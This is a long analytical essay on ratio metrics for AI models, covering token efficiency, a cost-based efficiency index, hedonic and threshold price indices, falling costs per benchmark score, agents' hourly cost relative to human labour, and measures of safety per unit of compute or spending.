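Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂Z + error.

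Dividing everything by Z gives

Y/Z = β₂ + β₁(X/Z) + β₀(1/Z) + error/Z.

The coefficient on spending, β₁, is the same in both equations, so the shared denominator hasn't created a false effect. The second equation can give a more precise estimate, because large teams probably have larger random differences in output, and dividing by team size makes these differences more similar in size across teams.

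The two positions are closer than they first appear. The ratio regression is safe only if it includes 1/Z, and analysts often omit that term, which assumes that β₀ is zero. Kronmal's advice is the better default for comparing AI models, because there is usually no theoretical reason to divide score by cost. Firebaugh and Gibbs's argument applies when the question is already about rates, such as whether spending per engineer raises output per engineer.

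### Splitting token efficiency into three parts

Kaiser and colleagues offer the most detailed test of a ratio metric against its parts. Their measure is correct answers per thousand tokens, E₀. A model can give a correct answer only if it finishes within the token limit, so accuracy is the completion rate, r_ctx, multiplied by the share of finished answers that are correct, r_logic. With average length written as E[T],

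E₀ = 1000 × r_ctx × r_logic / E[T].

The difference in log E₀ between two models is then exactly the difference in log completion rate, plus the difference in log correctness, minus the difference in log length. The table compares four models with OpenAI's o3, which had the highest efficiency on CogniLoad. A negative number means the part lowers the model's efficiency relative to o3.

| Model | Completion | Correctness | Length | Total | Efficiency relative to o3 |
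|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.06 | −0.90 | −1.08 | 34% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +0.02 | −0.96 | −0.63 | −1.57 | 21% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −0.22 | −0.45 | −0.94 | −1.61 | 20% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | +0.02 | −2.72 | +1.05 | −1.65 | 19% |

The last three models have almost the same efficiency for different reasons. MiMo writes much less than o3 but is nearly always wrong. EXAONE finishes its answers, but they are long and often wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is worse than o3 on all three parts. Unlike the ratio, the three parts show which change to try. A developer would try to improve MiMo's reasoning, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus might also benefit from shorter answers.

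In the split, answer length accounts for much more of Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency gap with o3 than completion does (−0.90 compared with −0.24), although Kaiser and colleagues describe unfinished answers as the main reason for Gemini's low efficiency. The two factors are related, because an answer that reaches the limit is also long, but even Gemini's correct answers averaged 11,817 tokens, more than twice as many as o3's.

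Across the 25 models, efficiency and accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.63. Kaiser and colleagues take this as evidence that the two measures disagree, and GPT-5 does rank first in accuracy but second in efficiency. However, accuracy is the numerator of efficiency, so the two would correlate even if accuracy and length were unrelated. In that case, if accuracy and length varied as much as they do in these data, the correlation between log efficiency and log accuracy would be about 0.76. The actual value is 0.64, which is lower because models that write more also tend to be more accurate. The rank correlation of 0.63 is therefore weak evidence either for or against the ratio.

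Some of the results depend on using tokens as the denominator. Counting characters instead hardly changed the ranking (correlation 0.98), so differences between tokenisers can't explain the ranking. But among the 15 open models that the researchers ran themselves on the LUMI supercomputer, efficiency per token correlated only weakly (0.325) with efficiency per hour of hardware time.

### Does efficiency carry over better than accuracy?

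Kaiser and colleagues' strongest argument for the ratio is that it ranks models more consistently across benchmarks. They compared 14 open models on CogniLoad, ProofWriter, GSM8K and ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. The table gives the rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks, with 95% intervals. The last column uses the number of tokens a model writes per unit of work instead of efficiency.

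| Benchmarks | Efficiency | Accuracy | Tokens per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogniLoad and GSM8K | 0.88 (0.72 to 0.98) | 0.59 (0.04 to 0.93) | 0.71 (0.35 to 0.95) |
| CogniLoad and ProofWriter | 0.71 (0.41 to 0.91) | 0.33 (−0.27 to 0.70) | 0.76 (0.48 to 0.92) |
| CogniLoad and ZebraLogic | 0.50 (−0.10 to 0.94) | 0.35 (−0.25 to 0.88) | 0.77 (0.49 to 0.94) |
| GSM8K and ProofWriter | 0.78 (0.46 to 0.96) | 0.30 (−0.36 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.46 to 0.94) |
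| GSM8K and ZebraLogic | 0.42 (−0.09 to 0.83) | 0.78 (0.57 to 0.92) | 0.60 (0.24 to 0.90) |
| ProofWriter and ZebraLogic | 0.58 (0.14 to 0.88) | 0.29 (−0.30 to 0.76) | 0.43 (0.02 to 0.78) |

The median is 0.64 for efficiency and 0.34 for accuracy, but the two intervals overlap in every row. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the method treats each model as independent even though several come from the same families, such as Qwen3 and Phi-4.

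The advantage also depends heavily on ProofWriter, where models' accuracy has little relation to their accuracy elsewhere. In the three pairs that don't involve it, the median is 0.50 for efficiency and 0.59 for accuracy. The six pairs are limited evidence because they come from only four benchmarks, and one unusual benchmark affects half of them.

Answer length alone might carry over between benchmarks just as well as efficiency does. Between CogniLoad and ProofWriter, the correlation was 0.622 for average token count and 0.679 for efficiency. A second calculation gives 0.705 for efficiency, probably because it leaves out problems that no reference model solved. With 14 models, a gap of 0.057 between two correlations is far too small to show that the ratio carries over better than length.

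Pairing each model's accuracy with its answer length may still add information. If accuracy and length varied equally and were unrelated, both within and between the benchmarks, the correlation for efficiency would be roughly the average of the correlations for accuracy and length, about 0.49. The actual figure is higher, possibly because models that answer accurately on one benchmark tend to write short answers on the other. Testing this would require shuffling the pairs and repeating the comparison with many more models.

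Tokens per unit of work, which Kaiser and colleagues call verbalization overhead, provides another test because it doesn't depend on whether the model's own answers are right. For each problem, they divide the model's token count by an estimate of the work it requires. In the table, this estimate is the length of a correct answer from the most efficient reference model that solved the problem. The median correlation is 0.73, higher than for efficiency, and overhead has the higher correlation in four of the six pairs.

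The result changes when the estimate of work comes from the benchmark itself, such as the number of steps in a GSM8K solution or the depth of a ProofWriter proof. The median correlation for overhead then falls to 0.58, compared with 0.61 for efficiency, and efficiency has the higher correlation in five of the six pairs. The results suggest that how much a model writes is a fairly stable trait, and that much of efficiency's stability comes from it. They don't show that accuracy divided by length is more stable than length alone.

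### The Token Efficiency Index

*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) combines several ratios into a score from 0 to 100 for how efficiently an organisation uses AI. All three authors work at Yasu, a company whose products include a dashboard for tracking AI costs. They used data from a public leaderboard where developers can share their use of AI coding tools. The sample covers 75 accounts in 39 organisations over 120 days, and 20 of the organisations have only one account. Spending ranged from $85 to $118,000.

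The index uses three measures.

- The cache hit rate is the share of input that the provider reads from its cache: cache reads / (fresh input + cache reads).
- The cache amortisation ratio shows how often an organisation reuses what it has stored: log(cache reads / cache writes).
- The premium model share is the share of tokens that go to the most expensive third of models. A lower share improves the score.

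These metrics compare some kinds of token use with others and don't measure how much work the organisation got done, so an organisation can improve its score while paying more for the same result. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 new tokens to its history at each step, stores them in the cache, and rereads everything it stored earlier. After n steps, the cache hit rate is (n − 1) / (n + 1), which rises as n grows.

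| Steps needed for the task | Fresh input | Cached input | Cache hit rate | Reads per write | Relative cost of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 82% | 4.5 | 1 |
| 40 | 40,000 | 780,000 | 95% | 19.5 | 8.1 |

The last column assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth as much as fresh ones. An agent that takes four times as many steps to finish the same task scores better on both cache measures, but its input costs about eight times as much. Its premium share stays the same if it uses the same model throughout.

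Wong and colleagues checked whether the three measures overlap. With each measure oriented so that higher is better, the correlations between them were −0.41, −0.30 and 0.08. The −0.30 is between the two cache measures. Both have cache reads in the numerator, which would make them correlate positively if the underlying counts were unrelated, so some other difference between organisations must outweigh that effect.

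They also report a Cronbach's alpha of −0.70. This statistic normally shows whether several questions in a survey measure the same thing, and it uses the same kind of variance identity as the test above. For three measures,

α = 1.5 × (1 − sum of the separate variances / variance of the total).

An alpha of −0.70 means the total varies about a third less than it would if the measures were unrelated. Organisations that do well on one measure tend to do badly on another, and adding the measures partly cancels these differences. Wong and colleagues interpret the negative value as evidence that the measures complement each other. The value does show that the measures aren't duplicates, but it also means a simple average hides much of what distinguishes the organisations.

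They therefore prefer a method called Benefit of the Doubt, which chooses separate weights for each organisation. It picks the weights that give the organisation its highest possible score, provided that no organisation would score above 1 with the same weights. Seven of the 39 organisations reached the maximum, several because the method put nearly all their weight on one measure. In those cases the combined score adds little information beyond that single measure. The shuffling test leads to the same conclusion, since an organisation with the best value on any one measure scores 1 however its other values are rearranged.

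To reduce the influence of outliers, Wong and colleagues' final version compares each organisation with 500 random groups of 15 peers and averages the results. Of the 39 organisations, 36 score above 90, so the score hardly separates most of them. The choice of method also changes the ranking a lot. The ranking from equal weights has a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the ranking from the standard Benefit of the Doubt method, and 0.54 with the ranking from the final version.

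The scores also depend on which other organisations are in the sample, because the best and worst set the ends of each measure's scale and the strongest peers determine what counts as 100. This contradicts Wong and colleagues' claim that a score keeps a fixed meaning whichever peers are included. The definition of a premium model is relative too, because a third of the models in use always count as premium, even if every price falls by half.

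The index has not been tested on how well it predicts an outside outcome, because the data contain none. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent ground truth for checking the scores. Instead, they changed one measure at a time for each organisation and recalculated its score. The score moved in the expected direction in 97.2% of 684 cases and didn't change in the rest. They point out that this confirms the software works as designed but doesn't show that a high score means an organisation is efficient.

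The lowest-ranked organisation shows why a measure of outcomes is needed. It scored 34.7 and sent 90.8% of its tokens to premium models, against the index's target of about 14.3%. Closing this gap would save about $72,150 by the index's estimate. But if the organisation uses expensive models because its work is difficult, switching to cheaper ones could lead to more failures and cost more overall. Wong and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much of the premium use a cheaper model could have handled equally well, which would require information about the quality of each answer.

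A proper test could use accepted code changes per engineer, adjusted somewhat for difficulty, as the outcome. An evaluator would check whether the index predicts this outcome for organisations left out of the fit, and whether it predicts better than total spending or any one of the index's three measures. With 39 organisations, the test could detect only a fairly strong relationship.

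## Reading a change in a ratio over time

When score per dollar rises tenfold in a year, the cause could be better scores, lower costs or some of each. Logarithms separate the two. If S is the score, C the cost and Δ the change between two dates, then

Δ log(S / C) = Δ log S − Δ log C.

Suppose a system solves 8% of tasks at $1 each, which is 8 points per dollar. Every row below shows a successor with 80 points per dollar.

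| Source of the gain | New score | New cost | Score's share of the change | Cost's share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | 8% | $0.10 | 0% | 100% |
| Score alone | 80% | $1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Both equally | 25.3% | $0.316 | 50% | 50% |
| A worse but much cheaper system | 4% | $0.05 | −30% | 130% |

The shares of a ratio's change that come from its numerator and its denominator add up to 100% only when the changes are measured in logarithms. If a score doubles and its cost halves, the ratio rises by 300%. Either change alone would have raised it by 100%, which leaves 100 percentage points that can't be assigned to either one. In logarithms, each change accounts for half of the rise.

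Cost is itself the product of the number of tokens and the average price per token, which can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold but the cost fell only about threefold, so the average price per token must have risen almost threefold. Someone who followed only token prices would have concluded that AI was getting more expensive.

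A price cut can also fail to reach the bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), Anthropic charged 75% less for storing text in the cache with Claude Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. The newer model still cost more per task on Artificial Analysis's index, $3.69 compared with $3.14, because its reasoning and answers cost more. (These figures come from a different version of the index from the one in the previous section.)

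The decomposition shows which part changed but not why. A lower price may come from cheaper chips, better software or a smaller profit margin. If the models and machines also differ between the two dates, as in the accuracy-per-watt comparison, the change in each part has several possible causes.

### Three ways to follow a price while models change

Anyone who tracks the price of AI has to decide what to compare a new model with. Suppose two models are on sale in January, one with a capability of 1 at $2 per million tokens and the other with a capability of 2 at $8. A year later both are still on sale at the same prices, along with two new models, one with a capability of 2 at $2 and the other with a capability of 3 at $8.

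A matched-model index tracks the prices of models on sale at both dates. Here it shows no change. The index omits the new models because they have no earlier price to compare with, even though one of them provides last year's best capability for a quarter of the price. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models to price software in its consumer price index.

In the threshold method, an evaluator picks a level of capability and finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. The cheapest model with a capability of at least 2 cost $8 in January and $2 a year later, a fall of 75%.

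A hedonic index uses every model on sale. It fits a regression of the form

log p = α + β × θ + δ_t + error,

where p is a model's price, θ its capability, and β the amount that one more unit of capability adds to the log price. The term δ_t is the price level at date t for a model of fixed capability. In this market β comes out at 0.83. The average log price hasn't changed, but average capability has risen from 1.5 to 2, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.42 in logs, or 34%.

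That is less than half the fall given by the threshold method, because the old model with a capability of 2 is still listed at $8. The threshold method excludes that model, since nobody has to buy it, while the hedonic index gives it the same weight as its cheaper rival. The threshold figure therefore suits a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while the hedonic figure describes all the models on sale.

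The hedonic calculation resembles the split of a ratio:

Δδ = Δ(average log p) − β × Δ(average θ).

In logs, cost per point changes by Δ log C − Δ log S, which fixes the weight on quality at 1. A hedonic index instead estimates that weight, β, from sellers' prices. If sellers charged the same for weak and strong models, β would be zero and the index would show no fall in quality-adjusted price, however capable the models became.

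### Zhu's index

Zhu applied this method to list prices, recovered mostly from archived web pages, for 3,208 models from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026. Each price is an average of the model's input and output prices, weighted three to one. Only 500 of the models had enough benchmark results to estimate their capability.

The capability estimates come from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. If s is a model's score as a proportion, Zhu assumes that

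log(s / (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d) + error,

where d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Few benchmarks cover both old and new models. Zhu therefore fitted ten "anchor" benchmarks first, all with at least ten scores from each side of July 2024, and placed everything else on the scale they define. The scale's zero is arbitrary, but this does no harm here. Adding a constant to every θ leaves the price changes as they were, and doubling every θ halves β.

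The price of extra capability changes over time, so Zhu repeated the regression in overlapping 13-month windows and chained the last monthly change from each. One standard deviation of capability added 0.80 to the log price in the first window and 0.44 in the last.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.51 a year in logs (0.11 to 0.89), while the prices of continuing models fell by 0.07. The quality-adjusted change is the sum of a price term and a quality term. The price term was +0.07 a year, the rise in the average log price of the models on sale. The quality term was −0.58. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, or 0.97 a year, and multiplying that by the median β of 0.56 gives about 0.55, close to the size of the quality term. All of the quality-adjusted fall therefore came from more capable models going on sale at roughly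 the old prices.

The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, and in both months the models already on sale contributed almost nothing. The main new models were DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini in February, and GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini in September. Zhu attributes 43% of September's change to GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall (+0.05, with an interval of −0.19 to +0.28). An annual rate calculated from such a series depends heavily on the starting month. Leaving out the first month's drop lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

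The end date matters even more. The first version of the paper used data through August 2026 and reported a fall of 0.73 a year. But August was the only month for which Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. New listings replaced almost all of July's, though many were for the same models. Among the 203 models with prices in both months, the median price change was zero. The apparent fall in August came from the change of data source, and the revised paper leaves the month out of its main result.

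### How six benchmarks changed the rate

Capability estimates contain errors, and Zhu's rate depends on how the analysis handles those errors. The main method draws 20 plausible values of capability for each model, calculates the index for each set and combines the results. The draws add random noise unrelated to price, which shrinks the estimated link between capability and price to about 61% of its size. Regression calibration instead moves each estimate towards the average for models that entered in the same month, and moves the least certain estimates most. The simplest option treats every estimate as exact. Zhu doesn't claim to know which of the three methods is right.

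A second uncertainty concerns the anchors. Two equally capable models should get similar scores on a benchmark whatever year they came out. If they don't, one possible reason is that the newer model saw the questions in training. Zhu could test nine of the ten anchors this way, and six failed: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC (a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI), GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K. Models from different years also differ in other ways, so the result is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it.

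Zhu then rebuilt the capability scale without the six benchmarks.

| Treatment of error | Annual fall, all ten anchors | Annual fall, six removed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

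The old and new scales rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.998. Yet the rate falls by about half under the last two treatments. (The 0.51 in the bottom row matches the headline rate only by coincidence.)

For example, suppose a model with a capability of 0 costs $1, and each additional unit of capability doubles the price. A new model arrives at $2. If its capability is 2 on one scale, an equally capable model would previously have cost $4, so the quality-adjusted price has halved. If its capability is only 1.5 on another scale, the earlier price would have been $2.83, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 29%. The new model ranks first on both scales, but a price index also depends on how far ahead it is. In Zhu's data, removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the average gain in capability, but it halved the amount that each standard deviation of capability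 added to the price.

Other checks on the scale were less demanding. Capability correlated at 0.93 with Epoch AI's own index of capabilities across 504 models, but Zhu says almost any competent measure would pass such a test. A stricter comparison, using answers to individual questions on five benchmarks, gave a median correlation of 0.73 and only 0.10 on chess puzzles.

The sign of the result is more certain than its size. The best estimate in each of the table's six cells is at least 4.7 times the fall for continuing models, although two of the intervals include zero.

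### The price of a completed task

To track the price of a task, Zhu also multiplied each model's price per token by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tasks. Three versions of this index gave annual log changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48. All three intervals include zero, and the first runs from −0.61 to +1.45.

Zhu's method can't tell whether the price per task fell or rose, so the data don't show that it stayed level. One reason is that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied them to every earlier month. Two thirds of the observations use a count from a later date, so the index can't show whether a model's token use changed. The three versions also cover different periods, the longest only 15 months.

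Gundlach and colleagues had better data for this purpose, because Epoch AI had logged the tokens that each model used on each benchmark. They multiplied these by the lowest available prices between April 2024 and November 2025, and fitted

log(cost of the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × log(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t + error.

Here β₂ is the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The main sample keeps only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For these, the cost of a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year on GPQA Diamond and on practice problems for the AIME mathematics contest. The result for software repairs was similar but much less certain, since it rests on 19 models. With all models included, the falls were smaller by a factor of almost two.

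Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the fall in prices. Anyone can run an open model, so its price should include little profit beyond the cost of the hardware. They therefore attribute the difference between closed and open models to competition. Dividing the fall in open-model prices by the fall in hardware prices left a fall of about threefold a year, which they credit to better algorithms in a broad sense. They describe this as similar to the 3.1-fold gain from models reported in *Intelligence per Watt*, but that gain took longer than a year.

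Hardware alone can't account for falls of this size. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Even if providers had passed that entire gain on to buyers, it would explain only a sixth to a quarter of a five- to tenfold fall, measured on a log scale.

Over the same period, the cost of running the most advanced models rose three- to eighteenfold a year. The two findings are compatible. Suppose last year's best model scored 50% at $1 per task, this year's best scores 80% at $3, and a new small model scores 50% at $0.10. A change in "AI efficiency" could then mean either the tenfold fall in the price of a 50% score or the drop in the best model's score per dollar from 50 points to about 27.

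Gundlach and colleagues measured how much of the progress in scores came with higher spending. They estimated how fast scores rose over time, then repeated the calculation with the cost of the run held constant. This cut the estimated rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond by about half. The difference was much smaller in mathematics and software, possibly because developers improved those skills through extra training that doesn't raise the cost of each run.

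### Thirteen times a year

The fastest recent estimate comes from Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It summarises a longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman with Luke Emberson, 2026), which used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each date since 2023, the researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score with any model, reasoning setting or token budget.

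The rate at which the cost falls varies by subject, from seven- to tenfold a year on games to 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. It varies more with how recently models first reached the score. The cost falls by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. For example, a model that OpenAI released in January 2025 reached 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for $0.0004. That is roughly an 80-fold fall each year, about six times the average rate, so a study that picked only striking examples would greatly exaggerate the trend.

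Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins. They also extend the trend back to 2021, but the direct measurements begin in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr asks how much investors are subsidising the price. Subsidies matter less for the trend than for the price level, because a constant percentage subsidy leaves the annual rate of decline unchanged. To produce a 13-fold annual fall through subsidies alone, a company that charged its full costs one year would have to charge a thirteenth of them the next, and far less the year after.

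A stronger objection, from a reader called Mira, is that completed work also requires retries, checks and someone to approve the result. Suppose an attempt costs $1 for the model and $4 for a reviewer. A 13-fold fall in the model's price lowers the total from $5 to $4.08, or by about 18%. After that, even a free model would save only another 8 cents. The price of finished work can therefore fall much more slowly than the price of answers, which is what the benchmark figure describes.

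### Why the rates differ

The table puts the estimates in the same units. A threefold fall means the price at the end of a year is a third of what it was at the start.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Annual fall | In logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, continuing models | Price per token of the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold | 0.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Price per token at equal capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 0.51 |
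| Zhu, cheapest capable models | Lowest price per token above two levels of capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6- and 2.3-fold | 0.46 and 0.84 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at equal scores | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question at a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13-fold | 2.6 |

In an earlier study, Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token at which a model reached various scores on six benchmarks. It found an even wider range, with prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues say their own figures are lower because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models generate, their data begin later, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

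A newer model can also need fewer tokens to match an older one. In the FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2 at low effort matched o4-mini with about an eighth of the tokens. Zhu's index treats each reasoning setting as a separate entry with the same price per token, so it leaves out the saving from using fewer tokens. The other two studies count that saving in full.

The chosen capability level also accounts for some of the gap. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold annual fall for the highest range of scores but only a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. The lower of Zhu's two capability levels, the January 2025 median, had a 1.6-fold fall, close to the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest scores.

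Weighting probably matters too, because a hedonic index that counts all listings equally gives the many models that few people use as much weight as popular ones. Zhu checked this for 56 models in 2025, using traffic on OpenRouter. Their quality-adjusted price fell about sevenfold a year with equal weights and about 21-fold when weighted by tokens. The intervals are wide, and the sample covers one marketplace and one year, but those rates are in the same range as Epoch AI's.

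Zhu's cheapest capable models became cheaper much more slowly than Epoch AI's, even though both sets come from the low end of the market. Fewer tokens could explain the difference, but Zhu's token data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices. It is also unclear whether the fall paused in 2026, as Zhu's index suggests, because Epoch AI gives only a single average for the period since 2023.

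Contamination could affect all three studies. GPQA Diamond, which Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI both use, is one of the six benchmarks that failed Zhu's test. The AIME practice problems passed that test but failed another, which compared models from before and after the benchmark's publication. If small new models score well partly because they have seen the questions, the price of a fixed score will appear to fall faster than the price of a fixed ability. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the Epoch AI paper discusses this problem as "benchmark-maxxing". Repeating the estimates with newly written questions would show how large the effect is.

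### Is AI labour becoming more expensive?

All these studies hold performance fixed. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord instead examines the hardest work each new agent can do. He defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the number of hours a person would need for that task. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, and each attempt costs $20, its hourly cost is $10.

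Ord read the costs for the numerator off a chart of how each model's time horizon grows with spending, which METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. He didn't use METR's total spending because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point, so the total can be many times what the result required.

Ord picked out two points on each curve. At the "sweet spot" the hourly cost is lowest. The elasticity there is 1, so a 1% rise in spending lengthens the horizon by 1%. Ord says diminishing returns also begin there, but on an S-shaped curve they begin earlier, while the hourly cost is still falling. At the "saturation point" the elasticity has fallen to 0.1. The last column below compares some of his readings with a human engineer at $120 an hour.

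| Model and point | Cost per human hour of work | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4, start of final plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3, 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | 292% |

These are costs per attempt. Half the attempts fail, so a buyer who could check results for free and retry failures would pay twice as much per success. The averages also understate the cost of the added time on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. The extra 75 minutes therefore cost about $230, or $184 an hour, which is more than the human rate.

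On the chart, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical uses will lag further and further behind METR's trend. That conclusion is stronger than his evidence supports, because he compared a handful of models by horizon length and did not plot cost against release date. He also suspects that the chart overstates the costs of OpenAI's models, which supply most of the high figures, because METR estimated those costs from an older model's prices.

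Dividing the AI's cost by a person's cost for the same task, as in the last column, adds little information about the trend. Human wages change slowly compared with AI prices, so the ratio rises or falls with the AI's hourly cost. The ratio does make the level easier to interpret, since at 100% the AI and the person cost the same. But the level depends on the operating point. From the same curve, one analyst could correctly report that GPT-5 costs 11% as much as a person, and another that it costs the same. Two analysts' findings about the trend conflict only if both used the same models, prices and operating points, and treated failed attempts in the same way.

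Rising hourly costs are also compatible with the falling prices in the other studies. Suppose the cost of a task that takes a person T hours is

c = k × T^a / g^t,

where k is a constant, g is how many times cheaper a fixed task becomes each year, t is time in years, and a shows how steeply cost rises with length. If the time horizon grows by a factor of m each year, the hourly cost at the horizon changes by a factor of

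m^(a − 1) / g.

If the horizon grows eightfold each year, with a = 2 and g = 5, the hourly cost rises by 60% a year even though the cost of any fixed task falls to a fifth. If g is 10 instead, the hourly cost falls by 20% a year. The result also depends on a, which nobody has measured well. GPT-5's costs imply a value of about 3.3 for tasks between 45 minutes and two hours, but that describes one model near its limit. A buyer could switch to a stronger model for longer tasks, so the lowest available cost would rise less steeply with task length.

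Epoch AI has argued that high initial prices don't last. In its example, an AI can replicate a complex web interface, but only at a cost of $50,000. If the price falls 5- to 10-fold each year, as Epoch roughly estimates, the same work would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 the year after. Ord also expects that buyers would have to wait for costs to fall, so the two differ mainly over how long.

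If Epoch AI's rate applies to agents' work, o3's $350 an hour would fall to the human rate of $120 in six to eight months. Ord predicts that this wait will grow longer with each generation, which would require the cost at the horizon to keep rising relative to human wages. He hopes that METR will plot hourly cost against release date for a larger set of models, which would test this directly.

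## Safety per unit of compute or money

Safety per unit of compute would be the harm a safeguard prevents divided by the computing power it uses. A limited search found no established metric of this kind, but some papers on safeguards report the two parts separately. *UpSafe°C* (2025), which adds safety components to an open model, reports the extra arithmetic (about 7%) alongside scores for safety, wrongful refusals and general ability. *SafePred* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate computers, reports safety, token use and response time.

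The closest named metric to safety per unit of compute is in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures the compute an attacker needs to reach a 50% risk of a harmful answer. Because the risk level is fixed and the attacker supplies the compute, a higher figure means a safer model. In one comparison, attacks succeeded about equally often against two differently trained versions of a model, but reaching 50% risk took about 11 trillion more operations for one than the other.

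When the compute is the developer's, the phrase can refer to three different quantities.

| Quantity | Formula | Decision it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score per unit of training compute | S / K | Whether to expect larger models to be safer without special effort |
| Safety gained per unit of compute added for a safeguard | (S with − S without) / (K with − K without) | Whether to run a safeguard, and which one |
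| Safety's share of spending | safety spending / total spending | Whether a developer is keeping a commitment |

A buyer has little use for safety per unit of training compute, because the developer has already spent it.

### Safety's share of spending

A spending share does not measure safety, but it is the only one of the three that a large developer has begun to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. The figure was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability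 equally. It also warns that some safety research depends more on people than on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The share that goes to safety depends on what the total includes. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety gets 5% of the lab's total compute but 9% of its research compute. Public targets also use different totals. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured by then, and a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of research budgets. Neither is directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%. The share can also be measured by headcount. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an outside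 estimate of 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four labs, or about 3%, though three of the labs said the estimate was too low.

Someone also has to decide which work counts as safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capability work, since a company facing a limit on capability research would have reason to relabel it as safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log every workload so that auditors can check the totals. They argue that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the entire share Gan's lab devotes to safety.

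A rising share can also be a sign of waste. A developer that replaces an expensive safeguard with an equally good one at a tenth of the price will report a lower share.

### What counts as more safety

Safety scores have no agreed zero point. A model without a dedicated safeguard still refuses some harmful requests, so measuring a safeguard's effect from 0% counts refusals the model would have made anyway. The incremental formula avoids this problem because the zero point cancels out, but dividing a score by training compute does not.

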